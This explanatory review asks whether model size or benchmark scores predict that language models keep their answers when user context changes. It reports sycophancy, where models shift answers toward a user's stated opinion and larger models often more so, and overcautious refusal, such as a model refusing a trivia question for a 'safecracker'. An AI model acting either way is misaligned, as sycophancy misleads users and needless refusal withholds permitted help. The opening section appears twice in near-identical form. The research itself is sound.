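# Do model size and benchmark scores predict whether a language model's answers stay stable when the user's context changes?

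## What user-context framing is and how robustness to it is measured

User-context framing is information about the user or their views, such as their job, age or existing beliefs, that accompanies a question without changing the question itself. People often mention such details when they ask a language model something, and many chat products store them and add them to later conversations.

Consider whether antibiotics cure the common cold. They do not, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act against bacteria. A user might ask a model about it in four ways:

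- with the question alone;
- with the words "I am a physician" in front of it;
- with the remark "I think antibiotics cleared up my last cold" in front of it;
- in a product that adds a stored profile to the question, here of a 34-year-old teacher who likes short answers.

The correct answer is no in all four cases. Its presentation can vary, because a physician may want more technical detail and the teacher wants fewer words. A model is invariant if it gives the same substantive answer when only irrelevant user context changes. Testing for invariance takes time and money, while model sizes and benchmark scores are often public, so buyers would benefit a good deal if larger or higher-scoring models were reliably more invariant.

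### Kinds of framing

Experiments on user context use five kinds of framing.

- An identity cue signals who the user is. The user may state it, or a name may imply it. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, for example, put short descriptions of the user in front of factual questions.
- A stated opinion tells the model what the user believes or wants to hear. A model that shifts its answer towards that opinion at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement shows sycophancy.
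- Memory or history consists of earlier conversations, or of a profile that the product has distilled from them.
- Writing style covers dialect, spelling and register. It overlaps with identity, since a dialect can also suggest who is writing.
- An assigned persona is a role that the model itself has to play, as in "You are a doctor". It describes the model and leaves the user unknown.

Results for one kind of user context may not hold for another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which three models were given the same racial group through first names, dialect, past dialogue or an explicit label. For each request for health, salary or legal advice, the researchers measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues.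 The correlation was about 0.99 between two different lists of names for the same group, 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Changing the type of cue made more difference than changing the group, with a correlation of 0.66 across cue types for the same group and 0.98 across groups for the same cue.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) compared six cues to a user's demographic group on seven models, across 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. When the user's message stated the attribute, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Real conversation histories produced significant differences in nine, and a name in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) did so in one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models may take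 an explicit mention as a request for tailoring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that because developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex, a stated label could produce a guarded answer where a name would not. Both explanations are conjectures, and a tester cannot assume which cue will have the larger effect.

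A user's opinions and identity also affect answers differently. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), which compares nine models, attributes sycophantic answers on the factual questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to the user's challenge rather than the user's identity.

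## What user-context framing is and how robustness to it is measured

User-context framing is information that accompanies a question and describes the user or the user's views without changing the question itself. People often mention their job, age or beliefs when they ask a language model a question, and many chat products store such details and add them to later conversations.

Consider whether antibiotics cure the common cold. They do not, since viruses cause colds and antibiotics act against bacteria. A user might ask a model about it in four ways:

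- with the question alone;
- with the words "I am a physician" in front of it;
- with the remark "I think antibiotics cleared up my last cold" in front of it;
- in a product that adds a stored profile to the question, here of a 34-year-old teacher who likes short answers.

The correct answer is no in all four cases. Its presentation can vary, because a physician may want more technical detail and the teacher wants fewer words. A model is invariant if it gives the same substantive answer when only irrelevant user context changes. Testing for invariance takes time and money, while model sizes and benchmark scores are often public, so a buyer would gain a good deal if larger or higher-scoring models were also reliably more invariant.

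### Kinds of framing

Experiments in this field use five kinds of framing.

- An identity cue signals who the user is. The user may state it, or a name may imply it. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, for example, put short descriptions of the user in front of factual questions.
- A stated opinion tells the model what the user believes or wants to hear. A model that shifts its answer towards that opinion at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement shows sycophancy.
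- Memory or history consists of earlier conversations, or of a profile that the product has distilled from them.
- Writing style covers dialect, spelling and register. It overlaps with identity, since a dialect can also suggest who is writing.
- An assigned persona is a role that the model itself has to play, as in "You are a doctor". It describes the model and leaves the user unknown.

Results for one kind of user context need not hold for another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled the same racial group to three models by first name, dialect, past dialogue and explicit label. For each request for health, salary or legal advice, they measured how much the cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues. The correlation was about 0.99 between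 different lists of names for the same group, 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Changing the type of cue affected the results more than changing the group, with a correlation of 0.66 across cue types for the same group and 0.98 across groups for the same cue type.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues on seven models across 24 combinations of task and demographic variable. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in nine when the cue was a real conversation history, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The researchers suggest that models may treat an explicit mention as a request for tailored answers. Young and Matthews (2026),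 in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, raise the opposite possibility, that a stated label could produce a guarded answer where a name would not, because developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex. Both explanations are conjectures, and a tester cannot assume which cue will have the larger effect.

A user's opinions and identity can also affect answers differently. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a comparison of nine models, attributes sycophantic answers on the factual questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to the user's challenge rather than the user's identity. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) found that a user profile stored in memory made Gemini 2.5 Pro's personal advice 45%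 more sycophantic but did not significantly change GPT 5.1's. In Llama 4 Scout, the raw conversation history had an effect, but they detected none from the profile.

### When the answer should change

A change of answer is warranted adaptation when the user's context justifies it. For example, if a user asks how much paracetamol to take and the stored profile gives an age of nine, the model should recommend a smaller dose than it would for an adult. Akpinar and colleagues report a clear case of unwarranted change, in which a model correctly named Greece as the country whose parliament is the Vouli but refused to answer when the user was a "skilled safecracker".

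Other cases are open to dispute. Weeber and colleagues asked models whether a user with certain symptoms should see a doctor. Doctors had checked the questions to make sure the right answers did not depend on demographics, and Tonneau and colleagues, who drew on the same collection, counted any difference between groups as bias. Yet Weeber and colleagues concede that the right answer may sometimes depend on demographics. For example, extreme tiredness with nausea is not an emergency for most men, but for many women it is a symptom of a heart attack. A model that tells more women than men with these symptoms to see a doctor may be biased or may be right, and its flip rate cannot distinguish between the two. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide before the test whether the user's sex is relevant to each question.

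Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, separate disputes of fact from disputes of value. The US compulsory draft applies to men and not to women as a matter of law, but whether a person from outside a Native American culture should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party depends on values that the tester has to declare. Their benchmark pairs questions where groups call for different answers with questions where they do not. One score measures how often a model recognises a relevant difference, and a second falls when the model draws irrelevant distinctions. They needed both scores because 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could get full marks by ignoring the user altogether.

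A model can also give everyone the same answer by taking a shortcut. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often default to a simple rule of equal treatment when a question requires them to identify a group difference and work out its consequences at the same time. Prompts that split the task into those two steps improved results across ten models. High invariance on one set of questions may therefore come from a rule that gives wrong answers on another.

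For factual questions the boundary is easier to draw. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) selects material for personalization by testing whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better. An answer with a factual error never qualifies, whoever the user is.

### Five measures, worked on ten questions

The figures in this table are invented. A model answers ten multiple-choice questions without user context, answers the same prompts again, and then answers the questions under three framings. Bold marks an answer that differs from the model's first answer to that question.

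| Question | Correct | No context | Same prompt again | Physician | Wrong belief | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | **B** | C |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | **D** | B |
| 4 | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | **C** | A |
| 6 | B | B | **C** | B | B | **A** |
| 7 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| 8 | D | A | A | **D** | A | A |
| 9 | A | B | B | B | **C** | B |
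| 10 | C | D | D | D | D | **C** |
| Number correct | | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes when the framing changes. It is 10% for the physician, 40% for the wrong belief and 20% for the stored profile.

The loss rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong when the framing is added. Of the seven answers that are correct without framing, three (questions 2, 3 and 5) become wrong with the wrong belief, a loss rate of 3/7, or 43%. One becomes wrong with the profile, or 14%, and none do with the physician framing.

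The accuracy gap is accuracy with the framing minus accuracy without it. Here it is +10 percentage points for the physician framing, −30 for the wrong belief and zero for the profile. Worst-framing accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of the framings, which here is 40%, with the wrong belief.

The noise floor is the flip rate when the identical prompt is run again. It is 10% here because question 6 gets a different answer on the second run.

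One measure is not enough, because the stored profile leaves accuracy unchanged even though it changes two answers, one for the worse and one for the better. On Question 9, the wrong belief replaces one wrong answer with another, which raises the flip rate without lowering accuracy. Real models can also have similar flip rates but different accuracy losses. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that one type of prompt change flipped about 19.5% of answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but accuracy fell by 6 points in the first and 8 in the second. A flip rate measures whether answers are stable, not whether they are correct, so a model that repeats the same mistake under every framing has a flip rate of zero. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) stresses this distinction for models that judge texts.

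### Reading a flip rate against the noise floor

Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented patient cases through a clinical model ten times each without changing anything. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled substances. Across six models, this rate of disagreement between identical runs, or floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A flip rate of 15% would therefore be well above the floor for the most stable of these models but below it for the least stable.

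Subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give the size of the framing's effect. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with yes with probability *p*. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the floor. If a framing shifts *p* by *δ*, the expected flip rate is the average of the floors with and without the framing, plus *δ*². A shift of ten percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above that average.

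The flip rate can even drop below the floor when the framing has a real effect. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 80% of runs for one patient and in 90% for an otherwise identical patient of another race. Two runs for the first patient disagree 32% of the time. One run for each patient disagrees only 26% of the time, because the second patient's answers are more predictable. A tester who compared 26% with 32% would wrongly conclude that race had no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing whether the changed answers lean one way. Such a test can still miss effects that run in opposite directions on different questions and cancel out. Repeated runs under both conditions are safer when the budget allows.

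Comparing against identical reruns may also be too lenient, since a framing adds words and any added words can change an answer. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on tasks that required calling software functions. At temperature 0, the least random setting, ten reruns changed the outcome on 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks. Harmless rewording barely changed overall accuracy but changed which tasks succeeded, and by the paper's measure of spread it caused 11 to 58 times more variation than reruns did. A careful test of user context therefore includes a control with irrelevant text of similar length. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a sham attribute as this control.

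Size is a poor guide to the floor in the few models these studies compare. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no ordering by disclosed size. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B varied more than Llama 3.1 8B on reruns but less under rewording. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 repeated its usual choice in 99% of repetitions, against 73% for the larger Mistral 7B. The floor therefore has to be measured separately for each model, at the settings the buyer will use.

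### What might predict invariance

A buyer who has not run such tests has three candidate predictors: parameter count, general benchmark score and domain accuracy.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), so the same number describes its size whether a buyer cares about memory or the computation behind each answer.

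A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides some of its layers into parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token through the few that score highest, and the model combines their outputs. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token, largely determine how much computation it needs. Akpinar and colleagues list about 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and 37 billion out of 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Both have more total parameters than a dense model of 70 billion parameters but use fewer for each token. A claim that size predicts invariance therefore needs to specify total or active parameters, but developers of closed models often publish neither count.

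A general benchmark score summarises performance on a broad test such as MMLU-Pro. Domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test of one field, such as medicine, without user context. It is directly linked to flips, because two correct answers to a question with a single right answer cannot differ. The two kinds of score can rank models differently. In tests by Akpinar and colleagues without any description of the user, Llama 4 Maverick scored higher than Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the hard science questions of GPQA (64% to 55%) but lower on biomedical research questions (49% to 53%).

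A model family is a set of models from one developer, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size. Comparing models within a family comes closest to testing the effect of size alone, although the developer may still train the smaller model on different data or for longer.

Post-training is the training that follows the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good replies. In preference learning, people or other models compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Either step can change how a model reacts to its user without changing the model's size. If raters favour replies that agree with them, training rewards agreement. Developers can counter this with examples in which the right reply contradicts the user. Weeber and colleagues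 found that answers correlated less between models (0.68 to 0.88) than between the cues they tested (0.91 to 0.96). They attribute this to differences in pre-training and post-training, and saw no clear effect of size.

The question is then whether a buyer can use a predictor to rank models by invariance, both within a family and across families. Within a family, the larger or higher-scoring sibling should have the lower loss rate on questions where user context is irrelevant. Across families, which is the comparison most buyers face, the same prediction must hold despite differences in architecture and post-training. A predictor that works within families may not work across them. For example, one developer's 70-billion-parameter model may be steadier than its 8-billion sibling but less steady than another developer's 27-billion model. The answer may also differ between stated opinions and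 identity cues. Settling the question requires many pairs of models. The panel of Weeber and colleagues contains two sizes from each of three families, and if size had no effect, the larger sibling would still have the lower loss rate in all three pairs one time in eight.

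## What accuracy and size can and cannot guarantee

A model that answers every question correctly, with and without the user's context, never changes a substantive answer. A less accurate model may change some, and its accuracy in the two conditions sets limits on how many.

### How many answers can flip

Suppose a model answers a share *a*₀ of the questions correctly without the framing and a share *a*₁ with it. Let *L* (losses) be the share it gets right only without the framing, and *G* (gains) the share it gets right only with it. Correctness then changes on a share *L* + *G* of the questions, and accuracy drops by *a*₀ − *a*₁ = *L* − *G*.

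The share of answers that flip is at least |*a*₀ − *a*₁|, and it equals this minimum when all flips go in one direction. If accuracy falls by ten points, for example, at least 10% of answers must have flipped.

A lost answer is right without the framing and wrong with it, so *L* cannot exceed *a*₀ or 1 − *a*₁. Similarly, *G* cannot exceed *a*₁ or 1 − *a*₀. The maximum of *L* + *G* is therefore the smaller of *a*₀ + *a*₁ and 2 − *a*₀ − *a*₁. When average accuracy is above 50%, the smaller is 2 − *a*₀ − *a*₁, the sum of the two error rates.

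| Accuracy in both conditions | Share of answers that can flip between right and wrong | Highest possible loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 to 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 0 to 20% | 11% |
| 70% | 0 to 60% | 43% |

The flip rate also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, but it cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, because every flip involves at least one wrong answer.

Researchers use the same arithmetic to study churn, the share of predictions that differ between two versions of a model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two versions with 90% and 91% accuracy, which may disagree on between 1% and 19% of cases. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run reached about 76%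 accuracy, so two runs could have disagreed on up to 48% of the images, but they disagreed on 15.2%. A different training method cut the disagreement to 11.6% while accuracy stayed at about 76%, so training can make predictions more stable without making them more accurate.

A language model's answers can also change without much change in its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after compression, which saves memory by, for example, storing parameters less precisely. Accuracy often stayed about the same because similar numbers of answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

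High accuracy guarantees that few answers flip only if the tester has measured it both with and without the user's context. Published benchmark scores usually come from questions without that context. A model that scores 98% on a benchmark might score 60% when users state a wrong belief, and between 38% and 42% of its answers would then flip. The guarantee also requires questions with agreed right answers. There is no such answer when a user asks what salary to request, so accuracy doesn't limit how much the advice can change with the user's identity.

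### The model's margin and the user's weight

Within these limits, the number of flips depends on how strongly the model favors its answers and how much the user's context shifts them. The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from any study.

A language model in effect scores the possible answers and prefers the one with the highest score. Its margin is how far its own answer leads the answer that the user's context favours. The weight of the user's signal is how much it reduces that lead. The answer flips when the weight exceeds the margin. If "no" leads "yes" by three points on the antibiotics question, a remark favouring "yes" needs a weight of more than three to flip the answer.

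Work on churn supports the idea that margins affect whether a model's answers change. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two versions of a classifier can disagree on an image only if their predicted probabilities differ in total by more than the smaller of their two margins. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that the density of margins near zero determines how many decisions change in compressed language models. Both papers study changes to the model itself, so they apply to user context only by analogy.

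Accuracy does not measure these margins. Suppose two models answer the same questions correctly, each with an average margin of three points. The first has a margin of three on every question, while the second has 5.5 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. A user signal with a weight of one would flip none of the first model's answers and half of the second's.

A larger model may have learned more facts, which widens its margins, but it may also infer the user's beliefs or wishes better, which gives the user's signal more weight. The table shows three invented model families in which both margins and weight grow with size. Each model's margins are spread evenly from zero to a maximum, so the flip rate is the weight divided by the maximum margin.

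| Family | Size | Maximum margin | Weight of user's signal | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: robustness rises | Small | 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| | Medium | 8 | 1.2 | 15% |
| | Large | 16 | 1.6 | 10% |
| B: robustness falls | Small | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| | Medium | 6 | 1.2 | 20% |
| | Large | 8 | 2.4 | 30% |
| C: robustness dips and recovers | Small | 4 | 0.4 | 10% |
| | Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 30% |
| | Large | 16 | 2.4 | 15% |

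Margins grow faster than the weight in family A but more slowly in family B. In family C, the medium model detects the user's view but still lacks the knowledge to keep its answer from shifting toward it. This would fit the dip at middle sizes in an experiment on climate questions. A buyer who tested only the small and medium models of family C would wrongly expect the large one to be even worse.

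The illustration explains why size need not predict robustness, but it can fit any result after the fact. It gives each model a single weight, although a real model reacts differently to names, dialects and stated opinions. A proper test would measure margins without the framing, then check whether they predict which answers flip.

### Invariance in a model that ignores its input

A model that ignores the user's context never changes its answer when that context changes, even when it should. For example, it would recommend the adult dose of paracetamol even if the user said the patient was nine years old. A program that answers "B" to every four-option question also has flip and loss rates of zero, but its accuracy is about 25%.

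Real tests can reward this kind of behaviour. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates the score of a rule that always answers "unsafe". The rule catches 100% of the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its answers are correct because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. F1, R-Judge's main measure, combines these two figures into a score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

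The rule scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records. Guessing would score the same. Llama 3.1 8B came close to following the rule. It labelled just 4% of the safe records as safe, and its balanced accuracy was 0.52. A model like this could look very steady under different user framings because it gives nearly every record the same verdict. The same problem arises with a model in an audit of pain assessment. It gave one fixed rating per case, so a test of invariance alone would have ranked it first.

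The remedy is to pair each test with one that penalises the opposite mistake. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. Testing only refusals would have favoured overcautious models. For user context, testers could use the paired questions in the benchmark by Wang, Phan and colleagues as a template.

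### What "Safetywashing" found

The margin model does not determine which pattern real models follow. One way to find out is to check whether models with higher capability scores also do better on tests of the behaviour in question. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of safety tests in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

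They ran 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have had only the initial training in text prediction, on 12 capability tests. These included MMLU, a broad exam, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. They used this combination as a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety test, where higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

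| Test | What it measures | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| BBQ, with enough information to answer | Answering questions about social groups | 76.8% | 83.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotyped guesses | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 14.1% |
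| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests largely tracked general capability. More capable models were more sycophantic, however, meaning they were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred. Among chat models, scores for resisting sycophancy also had a −66.8% correlation with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Base models showed nearly the same pattern, so post-training cannot be its only cause. In the margin model, this would mean that the weight of the user's opinion grew faster than the margins.

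Discrim-Eval comes closer to testing identity cues, because it changes the age, gender or race of the person a decision concerns. Its correlation with capability scores is 33.2%, below the 40% cutoff under which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. Capability scores would therefore have been a poor guide to equal treatment, and on the sycophancy test, models with higher scores tended to be more sycophantic. These results cover open models available by mid-2024, none larger than 180 billion parameters.

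### Why a correlation across models can mislead

A correlation across only a few models can easily arise by chance. With six independent models, it must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 14 it must exceed about 0.53. For rank correlations, the threshold with six models is about 0.89.

Wang, Han and colleagues found that correlations measured across a few models can weaken or disappear when more models are added. Among their first nine models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between this ability and safety on another benchmark also disappeared, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive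 or negative.

A single unusual model can also have a large effect on a correlation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that harmful behaviour correlates with both model size and capability. In one of its three test environments, leaving out a single model could reduce the correlation to 0.12 for size and 0.10 for capability. The size result depended heavily on one 13-billion-parameter model, and the capability result on one 0.5-billion-parameter model.

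Models from the same family are not independent observations. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so any quirk of that family's training is counted eight times in the correlation. If all 26 models were independent, a rank correlation would need to exceed about 0.39 to be significant. But they come from only nine families, and with nine independent observations the threshold would be about 0.70, slightly above the 0.67 found for sycophancy. The effective number of observations is somewhere between nine and 26, so the sycophancy result is less secure than the count of 26 suggests. Desai and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their margins of error.

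Mixing model families can also hide the trends within each one. In a larger set of models, Wang, Han and colleagues calculated the correlation between capability and safety separately for six developers. The correlations were positive for some developers and negative for others. They averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Models from different developers differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar.

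If every model scores between 88% and 91% on a test of 500 questions, sampling error of about 2.6 points either way can account for much of the ranking. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores bunch together, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Safetywashing*, by contrast, includes models from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and a trend across such a wide range may be of little help to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

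Finally, a measure of stability can itself depend on accuracy, which affects how the two correlate. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% under a framing and another's falls from 60% to 54%, and neither model corrects any wrong answers. Each has lost a tenth of its correct answers. The first model scores better on worst-framing accuracy (81% against 54%), but the second scores better on the accuracy gap (−6 points against −9).

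Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in tests of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, MMLU accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration error with a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

The loss rate avoids part of this problem, but lucky guesses still affect it. A model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score 70% on average. If it guesses again when the same prompts are rerun, it loses about 11% of its correct answers even though the framing hasn't changed. A model that knows 90% of the answers loses only about 2%. The loss rate therefore needs its own noise floor.

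Scores on a multiple-choice test of invariance may also track scores on a multiple-choice exam partly because the two share a format. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks shared a format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, predicted how similarly they ranked models better than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

### Audits since "Safetywashing"

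Later audits confirm that the link with capability depends on the behaviour tested. Desai and colleagues covered 31 model families, with open models of up to 685 billion parameters, and excluded eight benchmarks with bunched scores or formatting problems. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

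Wang, Han and colleagues found that a combined score from MMLU and GPQA correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Adding newer models weakened the negative correlation to −0.16, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a real change. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

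None of these results replaces the 2024 finding on sycophancy. Desai and colleagues do not treat sycophancy as a separate category, and Wang, Han and colleagues compared capability only with task success, blackmail or leaking, and jailbreaks. Testing whether larger models still give more weight to a user's opinion would require experiments that vary the opinion directly.

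## Experiments that vary model size while the user states an opinion

### The first results

The idea that larger models are more sycophantic goes back to Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), who tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Each prompt began with a short biography of the user. In a typical one, a user named Alice says she researches natural language processing, enjoys science-fiction novels and disagrees with a claim about her field. The model then has to agree or disagree with that claim.

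Larger models' answers matched the user's stated opinion more often. The trend already appeared in base models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made little difference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists this among the early findings that sycophancy can worsen with model size.

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the trend held for Google's PaLM models. The researchers compared base models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters with instruction-tuned versions called Flan-PaLM. They used questions from Perez and colleagues about NLP research, philosophy and politics, none of which had an agreed right answer. They counted how often each model's choice matched the user's view in 1,000 examples per subject.

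Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion model, and by a further 10.0% from the 62-billion to the 540-billion model. Instruction tuning also raised it at every size. The tuned 8-billion model repeated the user's view 26.0% more often than its base version, so tuning this model had a larger effect than making it almost eight times bigger. When the researchers removed the user's opinions, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched those opinions.

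Wei and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that larger models are better at working out which option the user would choose. A small model that cannot do this will match the user only by chance, so it will look independent.

To test whether a user's opinion makes a model less accurate, which these questions cannot measure, the researchers wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed. Without a user opinion, every model but the smallest rejected close to 100% of the sums. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, models of all sizes tended to switch to the wrong answer.

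### A repair that needed a large enough model

Wei and colleagues then trained the models further on examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for instance that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user, an invented professor, agreed or disagreed with each claim, but the correct reply depended only on whether the claim was true.

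They first removed every claim that the model misjudged when the prompt included no user opinion. A model that doesn't know whether a claim is true cannot learn from it to put truth before the user's view, and might learn to answer at random. The extra training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

On the opinion questions, the trained models matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The effect on the false sums was much greater. Models with at least 62 billion parameters rejected nearly all of these sums whether or not the user agreed with them, although the new training examples contained no mathematics. The 8-billion model instead agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it passed the filter by lucky guesses and so had little knowledge to prioritize over the user's opinion. The filter also mattered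 for larger models, since the 62-billion model behaved erratically without it.

Size therefore affected whether the extra training worked, but it did not determine how sycophantic a model was. A large Flan-PaLM model could fail the test of false sums before this training and pass it afterwards with the same number of parameters. The researchers also report that ChatGPT and Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests, possibly because of additional training or hidden instructions.

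### What later work changed

The result for base models did not hold for OpenAI's models. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran the NLP questions on them in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci gave the user's view an average probability of 53.7% (chance is 50%), and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%. A commenter reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. The only models that clearly sided with the user were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the models with further training.

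One of the original researchers suggested that the difference might come from how the results were measured, since the Anthropic team had counted questions and nostalgebraist had averaged probabilities. But counting questions gave similar results to averaging, and so did ending the prompt as the Anthropic team had. The discrepancy remains unexplained. Different training data is one possible explanation, in which case the original trend would hold for particular models rather than for larger models in general.

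Later work also questioned what a flip rate measures. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. These correspond to the weight and margin in the earlier illustration, but here the researchers measure them from the model's own probabilities:

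- The gap is log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer), taken before the user makes a suggestion.
- The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this gap.

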